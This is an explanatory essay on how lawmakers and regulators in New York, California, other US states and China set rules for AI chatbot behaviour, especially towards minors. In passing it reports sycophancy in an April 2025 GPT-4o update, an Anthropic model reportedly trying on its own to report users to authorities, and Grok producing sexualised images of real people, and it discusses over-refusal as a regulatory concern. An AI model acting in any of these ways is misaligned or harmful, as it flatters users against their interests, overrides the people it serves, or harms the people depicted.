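# Legislatures and regulators as judges of how AI systems should behave

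## What does it mean for lawmakers to rule on how an AI should behave?

Legislatures and government agencies have begun to decide how AI systems should behave, which used to be left mostly to the companies that build them. Many of these decisions concern ordinary conversation, such as whether a chatbot may tell a fifteen-year-old that it cares about her. A girl who has talked to the same program every evening for three months may well ask if it does. If the chatbot says yes, it claims a feeling that nobody can show it has. A flat no could hurt a teenager who has few other people to talk to, and a warm evasion may keep her typing for another hour, which suits any company that measures success by time spent. New York's legislature addressed this in a 2026 statute that forbids companion chatbots (conversational AIs that sustain something like a personal relationship with the user) from suggesting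 to anyone under 18 that the chatbot has emotions, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

A novel value question is a question about what an AI ought to do that neither the developer (the company that trains the model or offers it to users) nor any existing rule settled in advance. A ruling is any official decision on how an AI should behave, including a statute, a fine or written advice from a regulator.

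Developers try to settle such questions ahead of time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a long behaviour specification called the Model Spec, a written account of how the company wants its models to act, for use in training and testing. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors", because some situations turn up only when very large numbers of people use a product. Models can also behave in ways their developers did not specify. Researchers reported that an Anthropic model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the company had never explicitly encoded this behaviour.

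More foresight would not be enough, because the rules conflict. The Model Spec tells models not to lie and also to be warm. OpenAI resolves this by asking models to be polite without telling white lies, since those can amount to sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. That helps when a user shares a bad poem, but it helps less with the fifteen-year-old, since reasonable people could class "I care about you" as a white lie, a courtesy like "pleased to meet you", or a fair description of how the company trained the program to treat her.

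In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care covers attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This definition depends on what a chatbot does, whether or not it says that it cares. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says one purpose is for models to exercise good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, so the company evidently expects such gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases.

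Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, recalls H. L. A. Hart's observation that anyone who makes rules for the future is handicapped by ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule-maker had cars in mind and did not foresee an electric toy car, so he never had to decide whether children's pleasure should give way to other people's quiet, and he finds out what he wants only when someone brings the toy to the park.

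### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

In pretraining, a language model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of writing and uses them to continue any prompt with likely text. Caputo notes that it will probably follow "Once upon a" with "time". If a teenager asked a model at this stage whether it cared about her, it would probably say yes, as people in stories and chat logs do.

Developers then train the system further. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which human raters or other AI models judge the system's answers against criteria that the developer has typically written. Repeated rounds of training push the system towards answers that meet those criteria. Some systems also reason about the criteria before they reply.

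The behaviour specification sets the target for this training. In OpenAI's version, every rule has a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Instructions can override defaults, so a user who asks for a mocking "roast" will generally get one, although the document otherwise discourages abuse. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. These put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships and call for extra care with romantic roleplay. The fifteen-year-old's question therefore falls under principles about safety, real-world support and honesty, which leave the wording of the answer to the model.

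The product includes more than the model. Filters block some inputs and outputs. Memory lets the chatbot bring up what the girl confided last week, and break reminders may shorten the time she spends chatting. In December 2025, OpenAI was also starting to introduce software that predicts a user's age and gives the under-18 version to anyone whose age it is unsure of.

Lawmakers can influence an AI's behaviour at several points. A legislature can forbid a kind of output, and the developer then has to retrain the model or filter its replies. It can require a product feature such as an age check. It can also leave the behaviour to the company and regulate how the company decides. California did this in September 2026 with a statute that, Levy reports, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Even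 a law that never mentions chatbots can affect how they behave, because developers worry about liability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as part of one of its three goals, and its hard rules steered models away from illegal conduct.

In each of these cases, the law binds the company and affects the software only through the company. Kolt and colleagues, however, survey a separate line of research on building AI systems that consult the law themselves.

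### Statutes, regulations, guidance and enforcement

Imagine a country with a parliament, a consumer-protection agency and no rule yet about chatbots and children. The parliament passes a statute that bans chatbots from exploiting a child's emotional attachment. The statute binds every company in the market, and changing it takes another vote in parliament. But it doesn't specify whether a chatbot that tells a child "I care about you" is exploiting that attachment.

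The parliament could settle that point itself, or it could delegate by writing a statute that gives an agency the power to decide what the text left open. An agency, also called a regulator, is a government body that applies a statute and fills in its details. The agency publishes a draft, collects comments from parents, companies and anyone else who writes in, and then issues a regulation, for example that a chatbot exploits attachment if it says it is sad when a user under 18 ends a conversation. Lawyers call this procedure rulemaking. The regulation binds companies much as the statute does, as long as it stays within the power that parliament granted.

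Companies will still want to know whether an AI may say "I care about you", and the agency may respond with guidance, its published view of what the law requires. It might allow the sentence when it introduces a helpline number but not when it follows a user's attempt to log off. Guidance is not binding in the way a regulation is, but careful companies read it because it shows where the agency is likely to look for offenders.

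An enforcement action is a lawsuit, order, fine or recall against a particular company, and officials can take one without waiting for any of the earlier steps. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Levy, they alleged that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. In a suit like this, the states ask a court to decide after the event what a broadly worded law already required of a chatbot.

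### The incomplete-contract argument

The economics of contracts suggests one reason for outsiders to fill the gaps, even though the developer could keep improving its document. In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the objective that a designer gives an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts could not verify some conditions even if the contract included them.

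The standard example is a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the mover walks around the vase because he knows that his employer, others in his trade and, in a dispute, a judge would read a duty of care into the agreement.

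Let U(a, s) be the value that the designer places on action a in situation s, and R(a, s) the reward that the designer wrote down. The system takes the action r that maximises R, but the designer would have wanted the action u that maximises U, so the loss is U(u, s) − U(r, s). Testing can keep this loss small in the situations that somebody thought to test, but it can't guarantee a small loss in other situations, such as the one with the vase. Employers run the same risk with workers, but law and shared norms supply implied terms that bring the worker's choice closer to u.

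The comparison gives good reason to think that gaps are normal. A developer whose specification doesn't settle the fifteen-year-old's question may not have been careless, and no later edition will settle everything. The comparison also makes it plausible that institutions outside the bargain should fill some of the gaps. But it doesn't show that legislatures in particular should do so, since custom and courts also fill gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew a different practical conclusion, that researchers should try to build AI that can fill gaps the way people do.

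Large language models are fairly good at one version of this. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described an event that would trigger it, and asked people and models to predict the missing text. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. When the parties had chosen something unusual for their market, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, still higher than any human group's. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals go and the rest from the wording of the particular contract.

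Each of those hidden terms had a right answer, though, because the parties had agreed on it. Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for gaps that the parties left because they deliberately disagreed. The fifteen-year-old's case looks much more like disagreement. Her parents may want one answer and she another, while the company has its own interests. Skilled interpretation can't recover an agreement they never made, so somebody has to choose. That seems the best reason to involve a legislature, but it doesn't follow from the contract analogy itself.

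The analogy is weak in other ways too. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, handles vague instructions partly through rules about implied authority and partly by holding agents liable for misbehavior. Unlike the mover, a model has no wages to lose, so the penalty falls on the company, which must then work out how to turn it into training. Courts also have ways of keeping judges roughly consistent with one another, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* argues that alignment research has neglected them. Its proposed remedy starts by prompting a model to read one rule under twelve interpretive strategies, as twelve reasonable judges might.

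Statutes are also incomplete. The imaginary parliament that forbade exploiting a child's attachment had both of Hart's handicaps. It left the difficult decisions to an agency, which might pass some of them to a court or back to the developer.

### Four tests for a ruling

Four tests help to judge how well lawmakers fill these gaps: speed, knowledge, public authority and effect on behaviour.

Speed matters because the product keeps changing. OpenAI usually writes its specification for models no more than three months ahead of the present. Speed also matters because children grow up. A fifteen-year-old will be an adult in three years, so even an excellent ruling may come too late to help her if it takes four.

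To overcome the ignorance of fact that Hart describes, whoever rules on the chatbot's reply should know how teenagers respond to it and what else changes when a developer trains the model not to give it. A model trained never to express concern might also become colder in conversations about self-harm, which legislators would not have intended.

Public authority matters when the facts are known and people still disagree about aims, because somebody then needs the right to choose for everyone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) separates this issue from alignment, because a system may pursue good objectives while the public still questions the company's right to set them. Abiri's precedent is social media, where platforms gave far more people a way to speak but still faced a crisis over who had put them in charge of speech. Court-like procedures such as Meta's Oversight Board could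 improve the platforms' rulings but did not explain why the platforms should be the ones to rule. Kolt and colleagues similarly complain that companies often write behaviour specifications with too little public input or scrutiny. OpenAI is itself wary of this role, and says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good, because that would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

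A legislature has a democratic mandate, the authority that comes from winning an election, and agency heads can hold one indirectly when elected officials appoint them. This gives them a stronger claim to authority than a company has. It may not be enough, since Abiri defines legitimacy by what the governed believe, and people can lose faith in an elected body too. The mandate is also hard to reconcile with the demand for knowledge, because passing a question to specialists moves it further from the voters, and waiting for better evidence takes time.

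Finally, a ruling can be prompt, well informed and popular without changing the chatbot's answer. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the specification or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios to track how far its models depart from the specification. A legislator who gets a new sentence into a behaviour specification has changed what the developer aims for, but only evidence from actual conversations can show whether the girl now gets a different reply.

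## What have lawmakers and regulators told AI systems to do so far?

Lawmakers and regulators have used three main methods to specify how a chatbot should behave. New York's legislature listed outputs that a chatbot may not produce for a child. California mostly requires companies to adopt safety procedures, write them down and let outsiders check them. Chinese regulators set broad duties and have companies measure a model's answers against numerical thresholds. Each method leaves some value questions for the developer to settle.

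### New York's twelve clauses

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's statute on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse identifies the signed bill as S9051B, the second amended version of a bill Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in January. That version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Press accounts of the signed law match this version on nearly every point.

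Clauses (a) to (e) deal with how a chatbot presents itself and talks about feelings. Clause (a) bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". Read literally, this stops a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history class. Clause (b) bans any suggestion that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or acts as an authority figure. Clause (c) covers anything "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the child asked for it, so the chatbot can't tell a boy which of two songs it prefers. Clause (d) bans flattery and sycophancy, and clause (e) bans unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response.

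Clause (f) bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it acquired the information more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep such information, but the clause restricts only its use. The likely aim is to stop a product from acting like a friend who remembers everything, but the clause has some odd results. If a girl mentions a peanut allergy on Monday, the chatbot may not take it into account when she asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. If she says one night that she wants to die, the clause seems to forbid the chatbot from using that fact the next morning, even though a school counsellor would focus on it.

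Clause (g) forbids deceiving minors about the "mechanical and non-sentient nature" of the chatbot. The legislature thus took a position on machine sentience, which some philosophers regard as an open question. The standard for deception is strict because it covers outputs that tend to mislead even "credulous and unthinking minors". Clause (h) lets the attorney general add features by regulation.

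The other four clauses are closer to what most people would expect from a child-safety law. Clause (i) bans outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse. Clause (j) bans encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid help from professionals and suitable adults. Clause (l) bans sexually explicit material. Clause (k), which is harder to interpret, bans outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the chatbot's own safety guardrails. The company sets those guardrails, so the clause restricts a company less if its guardrails are weak.

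The law has "companion" in its title but covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT as well as an app that sells virtual boyfriends. A company must withhold the twelve features from every user in New York until it has established by an approved method that the user is an adult, so an adult who refuses the age check gets the children's version. *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that a user's own word is enough to show that she is a minor but not that she is an adult.

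### Two clauses applied to a fifteen-year-old

If the fifteen-year-old in New York asks the chatbot whether it cares about her, the reply "Yes, I care about you" would breach clause (a) on almost any reading, because caring about someone is a human emotion. The chatbot would comply if it said "No, I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings." To this extent, the legislature has answered a question that OpenAI's behaviour specification left to the model.

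A developer would probably prefer a gentler answer, such as "I'm an AI, so I don't feel things the way you do, but I'm here whenever you need me," but this is much harder to judge. The first half satisfies clause (a) by denying human emotions, but it implies some other kind of feeling, which may mislead her about the "non-sentient nature" in clause (g). The second half sounds like a friend talking, and clause (b) bans even implying a personal relationship. The chatbot could instead ask if she has been feeling lonely, as a kind adult might. But she asked about the chatbot's feelings, not her own, so the question could count as unsolicited under clause (e).

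Clause (d) is hard to apply when she pastes in a school essay, because the statute defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. "This is brilliant, you're a born writer" is flattery if the essay is ordinary, and "Your opening works, but the second paragraph loses the thread" clearly isn't. "Great job, this is a big improvement" could be either, since it may be true and a good teacher might say the same. Nobody can tell from the text whether accurate praise counts, or whether the company's motive matters.

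The January version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), banned flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. Legislators later removed that condition, so the clause now also covers compliments that endanger nobody. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, describes the ban as covering flattery designed to keep children engaged. The clause doesn't include that limit, though it would be a sensible one.

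### Objections, exemptions and the sponsors' answer

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI policy, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' lobby, points out that an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" would be giving a personal opinion, and that a mental health app that opens with "How are you feeling?" would be asking an unprompted emotional question. The council also objects that a company could be liable even if its chatbot said in every conversation that it was an AI.

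The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued in a letter that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring software that adapts to the pupil and special-education tools that motivate learners through emotional engagement. It expected some teenagers to move to foreign companion apps outside the reach of American law. It also objected to a single age limit of 18, arguing that a sixteen-year-old researching a school project differs from a seven-year-old playing games. It proposed protecting only children under 13.

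These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, and both were commenting on earlier versions of the bill. The Business Council objected to a ban on the pronouns "I", "my" and "me", which would have outlawed "I found three options for you", and to a provision that let injured individuals sue. Legislators removed the ban and the provision before the bill reached the governor. But they kept the broad definition of a chatbot and the clauses on opinions, emotional questions and memory, so the objection about tutoring still applies.

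The exemptions cover customer service, systems that a business uses internally, and tools that solely provide "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", a category that legislators added after the January version. A customer service bot or research tool qualifies only if it is unable to respond on topics outside its purpose. A tutor that can discuss only mathematics might therefore qualify as a research or technical aid, though the statute doesn't mention education. A general assistant that a pupil uses for homework can't qualify, because it also responds on other topics. Public schools may have lost an exemption during the amendments. In January the exemption for internal systems included state and local government agencies, but the final version mentions only business entities.

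The sponsors have said little to defend the law's wording. According to LaCasse, Gonzalez said the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", and Assemblymember Alex Bores called it the strongest such law in the country. Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose sixteen-year-old son died by suicide after prolonged use of a chatbot. Those remarks explain why the sponsors wanted a law, but a much narrower one could have banned encouragement of suicide. The amendments are a better answer to the critics, and the attorney general can clarify more by regulation.

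There is also a reasonable case for a broad clause. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. With that many users, a company has a strong incentive to design around a narrow list of prohibitions. If the law banned only "I love you", a product could say "I missed you" instead. A broad clause prevents this, but it also makes ordinary encouragement legally risky.

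New York's legislature has decided that children should not have simulated friends, even helpful ones, and that the same rule should protect a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. Developers still have to decide what a chatbot should say to a lonely child instead of the banned sentences. The statute gives them little reason to choose a warm reply, because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and no clause penalises cold or unhelpful replies.

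### California's duty to have a procedure

California began with a lighter law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It forbids companies to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes the law's other duties. A company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the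 chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

These duties would hardly affect the fifteen-year-old's conversation. A companion app could still tell her every evening that it loved her, as long as the notices appeared on time. SB 243 gives companies more reason to worry about what happens if she is in danger. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

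In 2025 the legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any language model can produce harmful text if a user pushes it hard enough, so the bill could have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for children. Newsom vetoed it and promised to build on SB 243 instead.

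California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires risk assessments and audits. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law also imposes time limits for minors and requires mental health resources, safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies can be held liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law. According to *SB 1119* (2026), a summary by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, the risk assessment is annual and the audit reports stay confidential.

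An April 2026 draft of a twin bill, AB 2023, shows in more detail what legislators had in mind for the assessment. A company would first assess how likely its chatbot was to cause a "covered harm", meaning foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm to a reasonable child, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or discrimination. It would consider differences between age groups, academic research and evidence from actual use. It would then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, document them, and publish a child safety policy.

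Under this approach, the company does most of the weighing of benefits against risks. Suppose its data show that a warm chatbot comforts most lonely teenagers but makes a few withdraw from their friends. New York's list doesn't let the company consider the comfort at all. Under the April draft, the company could keep some of the warmth, reduce the risk with usage reminders and explain why this was reasonable. An auditor could then check whether the company had done the assessment and carried out the measures. It is less clear how an auditor would decide that the company had struck the wrong balance, and if the reports are confidential, the public can't easily argue about the balance either.

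The draft banned some outputs directly. A company would need measures to stop its chatbot from claiming to a child to be sentient, conscious or human, from discouraging breaks, and from soliciting gifts. The company would also have to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, and unlike New York's legislators, the drafters tried to define the term. A reply was sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and excessively so if it was likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

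This definition gives a clearer answer about the school essay. It would allow "Great job, this is a big improvement," because one encouraging remark is unlikely to impair anyone's autonomy. It would probably also allow "You're a born writer," but it might not allow a steady supply of such praise designed to keep her typing. Because the definition doesn't mention truth, true praise could count as sycophantic if it served mainly to increase engagement, and a false compliment with no effect on engagement would not count. The committee's analysis cited research suggesting why legislators focused on engagement. People who received sycophantic answers came to trust the AI more and wanted to use it more, so a company could profit from sycophancy.

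California also leaves more decisions to parents. In the April draft, the default settings limited a child to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and deleted conversation history within 48 hours, but a parent could change them. Parents can't change New York's twelve-hour limit. If a parent had linked accounts with the child, the company would by default notify the parent within 24 hours of signs of a substantial risk. That may save a life, but it could also discourage a teenager from confiding anything, particularly if she wants to talk about her parents. The draft partly addressed this by requiring the company to warn her that it might notify a parent.

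### Other states and the definition of a companion

Most other American states with chatbot laws have followed the earlier, simpler model of disclosure and crisis referral. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven states with companion chatbot laws by mid-year: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii joined them by July, making twelve. A broader count would reach at least fifteen by adding New Hampshire, Utah and Maine, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025.

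The companion laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people at risk of suicide to a crisis service. Most also require measures to protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation. Georgia and Washington extend the crisis rules to self-harm connected with eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extend them to threats against other people.

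Even the rules on reminders reflect small value judgements. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require this only for minors, which suggests that their legislators thought adults could talk to a machine for hours without one. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A company could comply with all of these rules by using the strictest interval everywhere, but it would then interrupt adults in California, where the law does not require reminders for them.

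The states disagree more seriously about which products to regulate. Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes definitions based on capability, behaviour and intent:

- California's SB 243 looks at capability. A companion chatbot is a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.
- New York's 2025 companion law looks at behaviour. The system must simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.
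- The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, looks at intent, meaning whether the company designed or marketed the system as a companion.

A company might sell a homework assistant as a study aid. The assistant remembers its users and will chat about a bad day if a pupil brings it up, but never asks about her feelings first. It may well count as a companion under California's law, because it can meet a social need. It probably doesn't under New York's 2025 law, because it doesn't ask unprompted questions about feelings, or under the GUARD Act, because nobody markets it as a friend. New York's 2026 law avoids this problem by covering almost any generative chatbot, which is why the dispute about tutoring arose there.

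A definition based on intent is the easiest for a company to avoid, because it can change its advertising. One based on capability is harder to avoid but less useful for separating products, since most good conversational models can now meet some social needs. One based on behaviour seems closest to what worries parents, but a developer can avoid it by removing one feature from a system that might still keep a teenager up until three in the morning.

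Many bills exempt customer service or workplace tools, but the same chatbot may answer a billing question and then give advice about a break-up. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many proposals don't specify whether such a system's main purpose determines if it is exempt. New York's 2026 law addresses this by limiting the customer service exemption to systems that can't discuss anything else.

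### China's numerical test

Chinese regulators began with general commands too. Their 2023 regulation on generative AI required companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" but gave no test for whether a model did so. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes how TC260, the technical standards group of China's internet regulator, filled this gap some months later with a document on how to test training data and model outputs.

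The document, TC260-003, dates from February 2024. Its appendix lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One has questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300. The other has questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, or a person's gender, age and health, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to do it, and it submits the results when it registers the service. A national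 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced these requirements in November 2025 and kept the same general approach.

The New York and California laws described above have no equivalent of the second refusal test. A developer that fears punishment for bad answers can protect itself by making the model refuse anything sensitive, and TC260-003 limits this strategy. It sets the same 5% tolerance for failing to refuse and for refusing too often, so officials have decided how to weigh the two errors against each other. New York's statute penalises only the forbidden output, so the developer decides how much useful conversation to give up to avoid it.

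The figures are less exact than they look. In a sample of 300 questions, a 95% pass mark allows 15 failures, so a model that would refuse only 94% of such questions in the long run would still pass more than a quarter of the time by chance. The company also writes the questions, which gives it some influence over how hard the test is. The state chooses the forbidden subjects and the permitted error rate, but the company makes thousands of small judgements, using people or another model, about whether an answer on ethnic policy or a historical figure is acceptable.

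A refusal test also doesn't help much with the fifteen-year-old, because a chatbot could pass it and still encourage her to depend on it. China addressed that problem in separate measures on human-like AI, in force since July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, the measures cover services that simulate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They expressly exclude learning and education services, so a Chinese tutoring company has a clearer exemption than one in New York.

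The measures prohibit "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency, and manipulating people into decisions that harm them. Companies may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships, such as virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. After every two consecutive hours, companies must tell users how long they have been talking. They must also let users leave when they ask to, a rule that a chatbot would breach by pleading with a user to stay.

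If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining what the user thought was a private conversation could make things worse. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launching a human-like service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

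The Chinese rules seem more permissive than New York's about virtual friendship. A fifteen-year-old in Shanghai can't have a virtual boyfriend, but the rules don't list virtual friends among their prohibited examples, and at her age she doesn't need her guardian's consent. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, even when someone's life or health suffers, although officials can order a company to stop providing the service. Regulators have left companies to decide when friendliness becomes excessive catering, at least until a technical standard includes a test for it.

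TC260 had called for submissions on an accompanying standard by February 2026. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee, proposed counting an interaction as emotional if it meets any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". A chatbot that detected that the girl was lonely and softened its tone would qualify, even if it never claimed to care about her.

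## How fast can a legislature answer a new question?

Legislators may not take up a problem with an AI system for months, a bill may stall in committee, a governor may put off signing it, and the text may give companies another year to comply. To see where the time goes, it helps to record when the behaviour appears, when a legislator introduces a bill, when the legislature passes it, and when the law applies. The first date is the least certain, because a chatbot may behave badly for a long time before anyone outside the company notices.

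### Flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, completing the release the next day. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted five days.

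OpenAI was quick partly because it was repairing its own mistake. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its behaviour specification already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

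New York's ban on flattering minors took much longer. Senator Gonzalez introduced the bill on 27 January 2026, 277 days after OpenAI finished releasing the update. A committee approved it on 25 February, at its first meeting of the session, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). The Senate passed it unanimously on Thursday, 4 June, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. The Assembly did the same the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it applies from 1 January 2027, 616 days after OpenAI finished the release. The legislature spent 129 of those days considering the bill.

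The longest wait came before anyone introduced a bill, probably in part because of the calendar. New York's legislature does most of its work between January and early June, so a problem that emerges in late April is hard to deal with in the same year. (The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year.) Hochul signed the bill 145 days after the final vote and six days before the election. She had made reining in technology companies part of her re-election campaign, so the timing may have been political.

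Companies have had the least time of anyone. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, which with an October signature meant late April 2027. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaving companies 65 days to change their products and set up age checks. LaCasse calls this a short turnaround.

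The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair to New York. OpenAI withdrew one version of one model and could release another flattering version at any time, while the statute covers nearly every chatbot company that serves children in the state. Its sponsors also weren't responding to the GPT-4o update in particular. New York has moved faster on easier questions. WSKG (2025) reported that legislators put an earlier set of chatbot rules, on disclosure and suicide referrals, into the state budget they passed in May 2025. Those rules were in force by November, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Still, a girl who was fifteen when GPT-4o began flattering users will be sixteen or seventeen when the ban takes effect.

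### Grok's images of real people

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can prompt it publicly by replying to a post. In May 2025, journalists reported that men were using it to undress women in photographs. The practice surged in late December. By one count, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026.

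The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called this "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. Non-subscribers could still make the images through X's editing button or Grok's own app. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer alter pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear the next morning. In June 2026 people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. Developers are therefore not always fast. OpenAI needed five days, but xAI took about eight months from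 the first reports to impose a serious restriction, and even that was incomplete.

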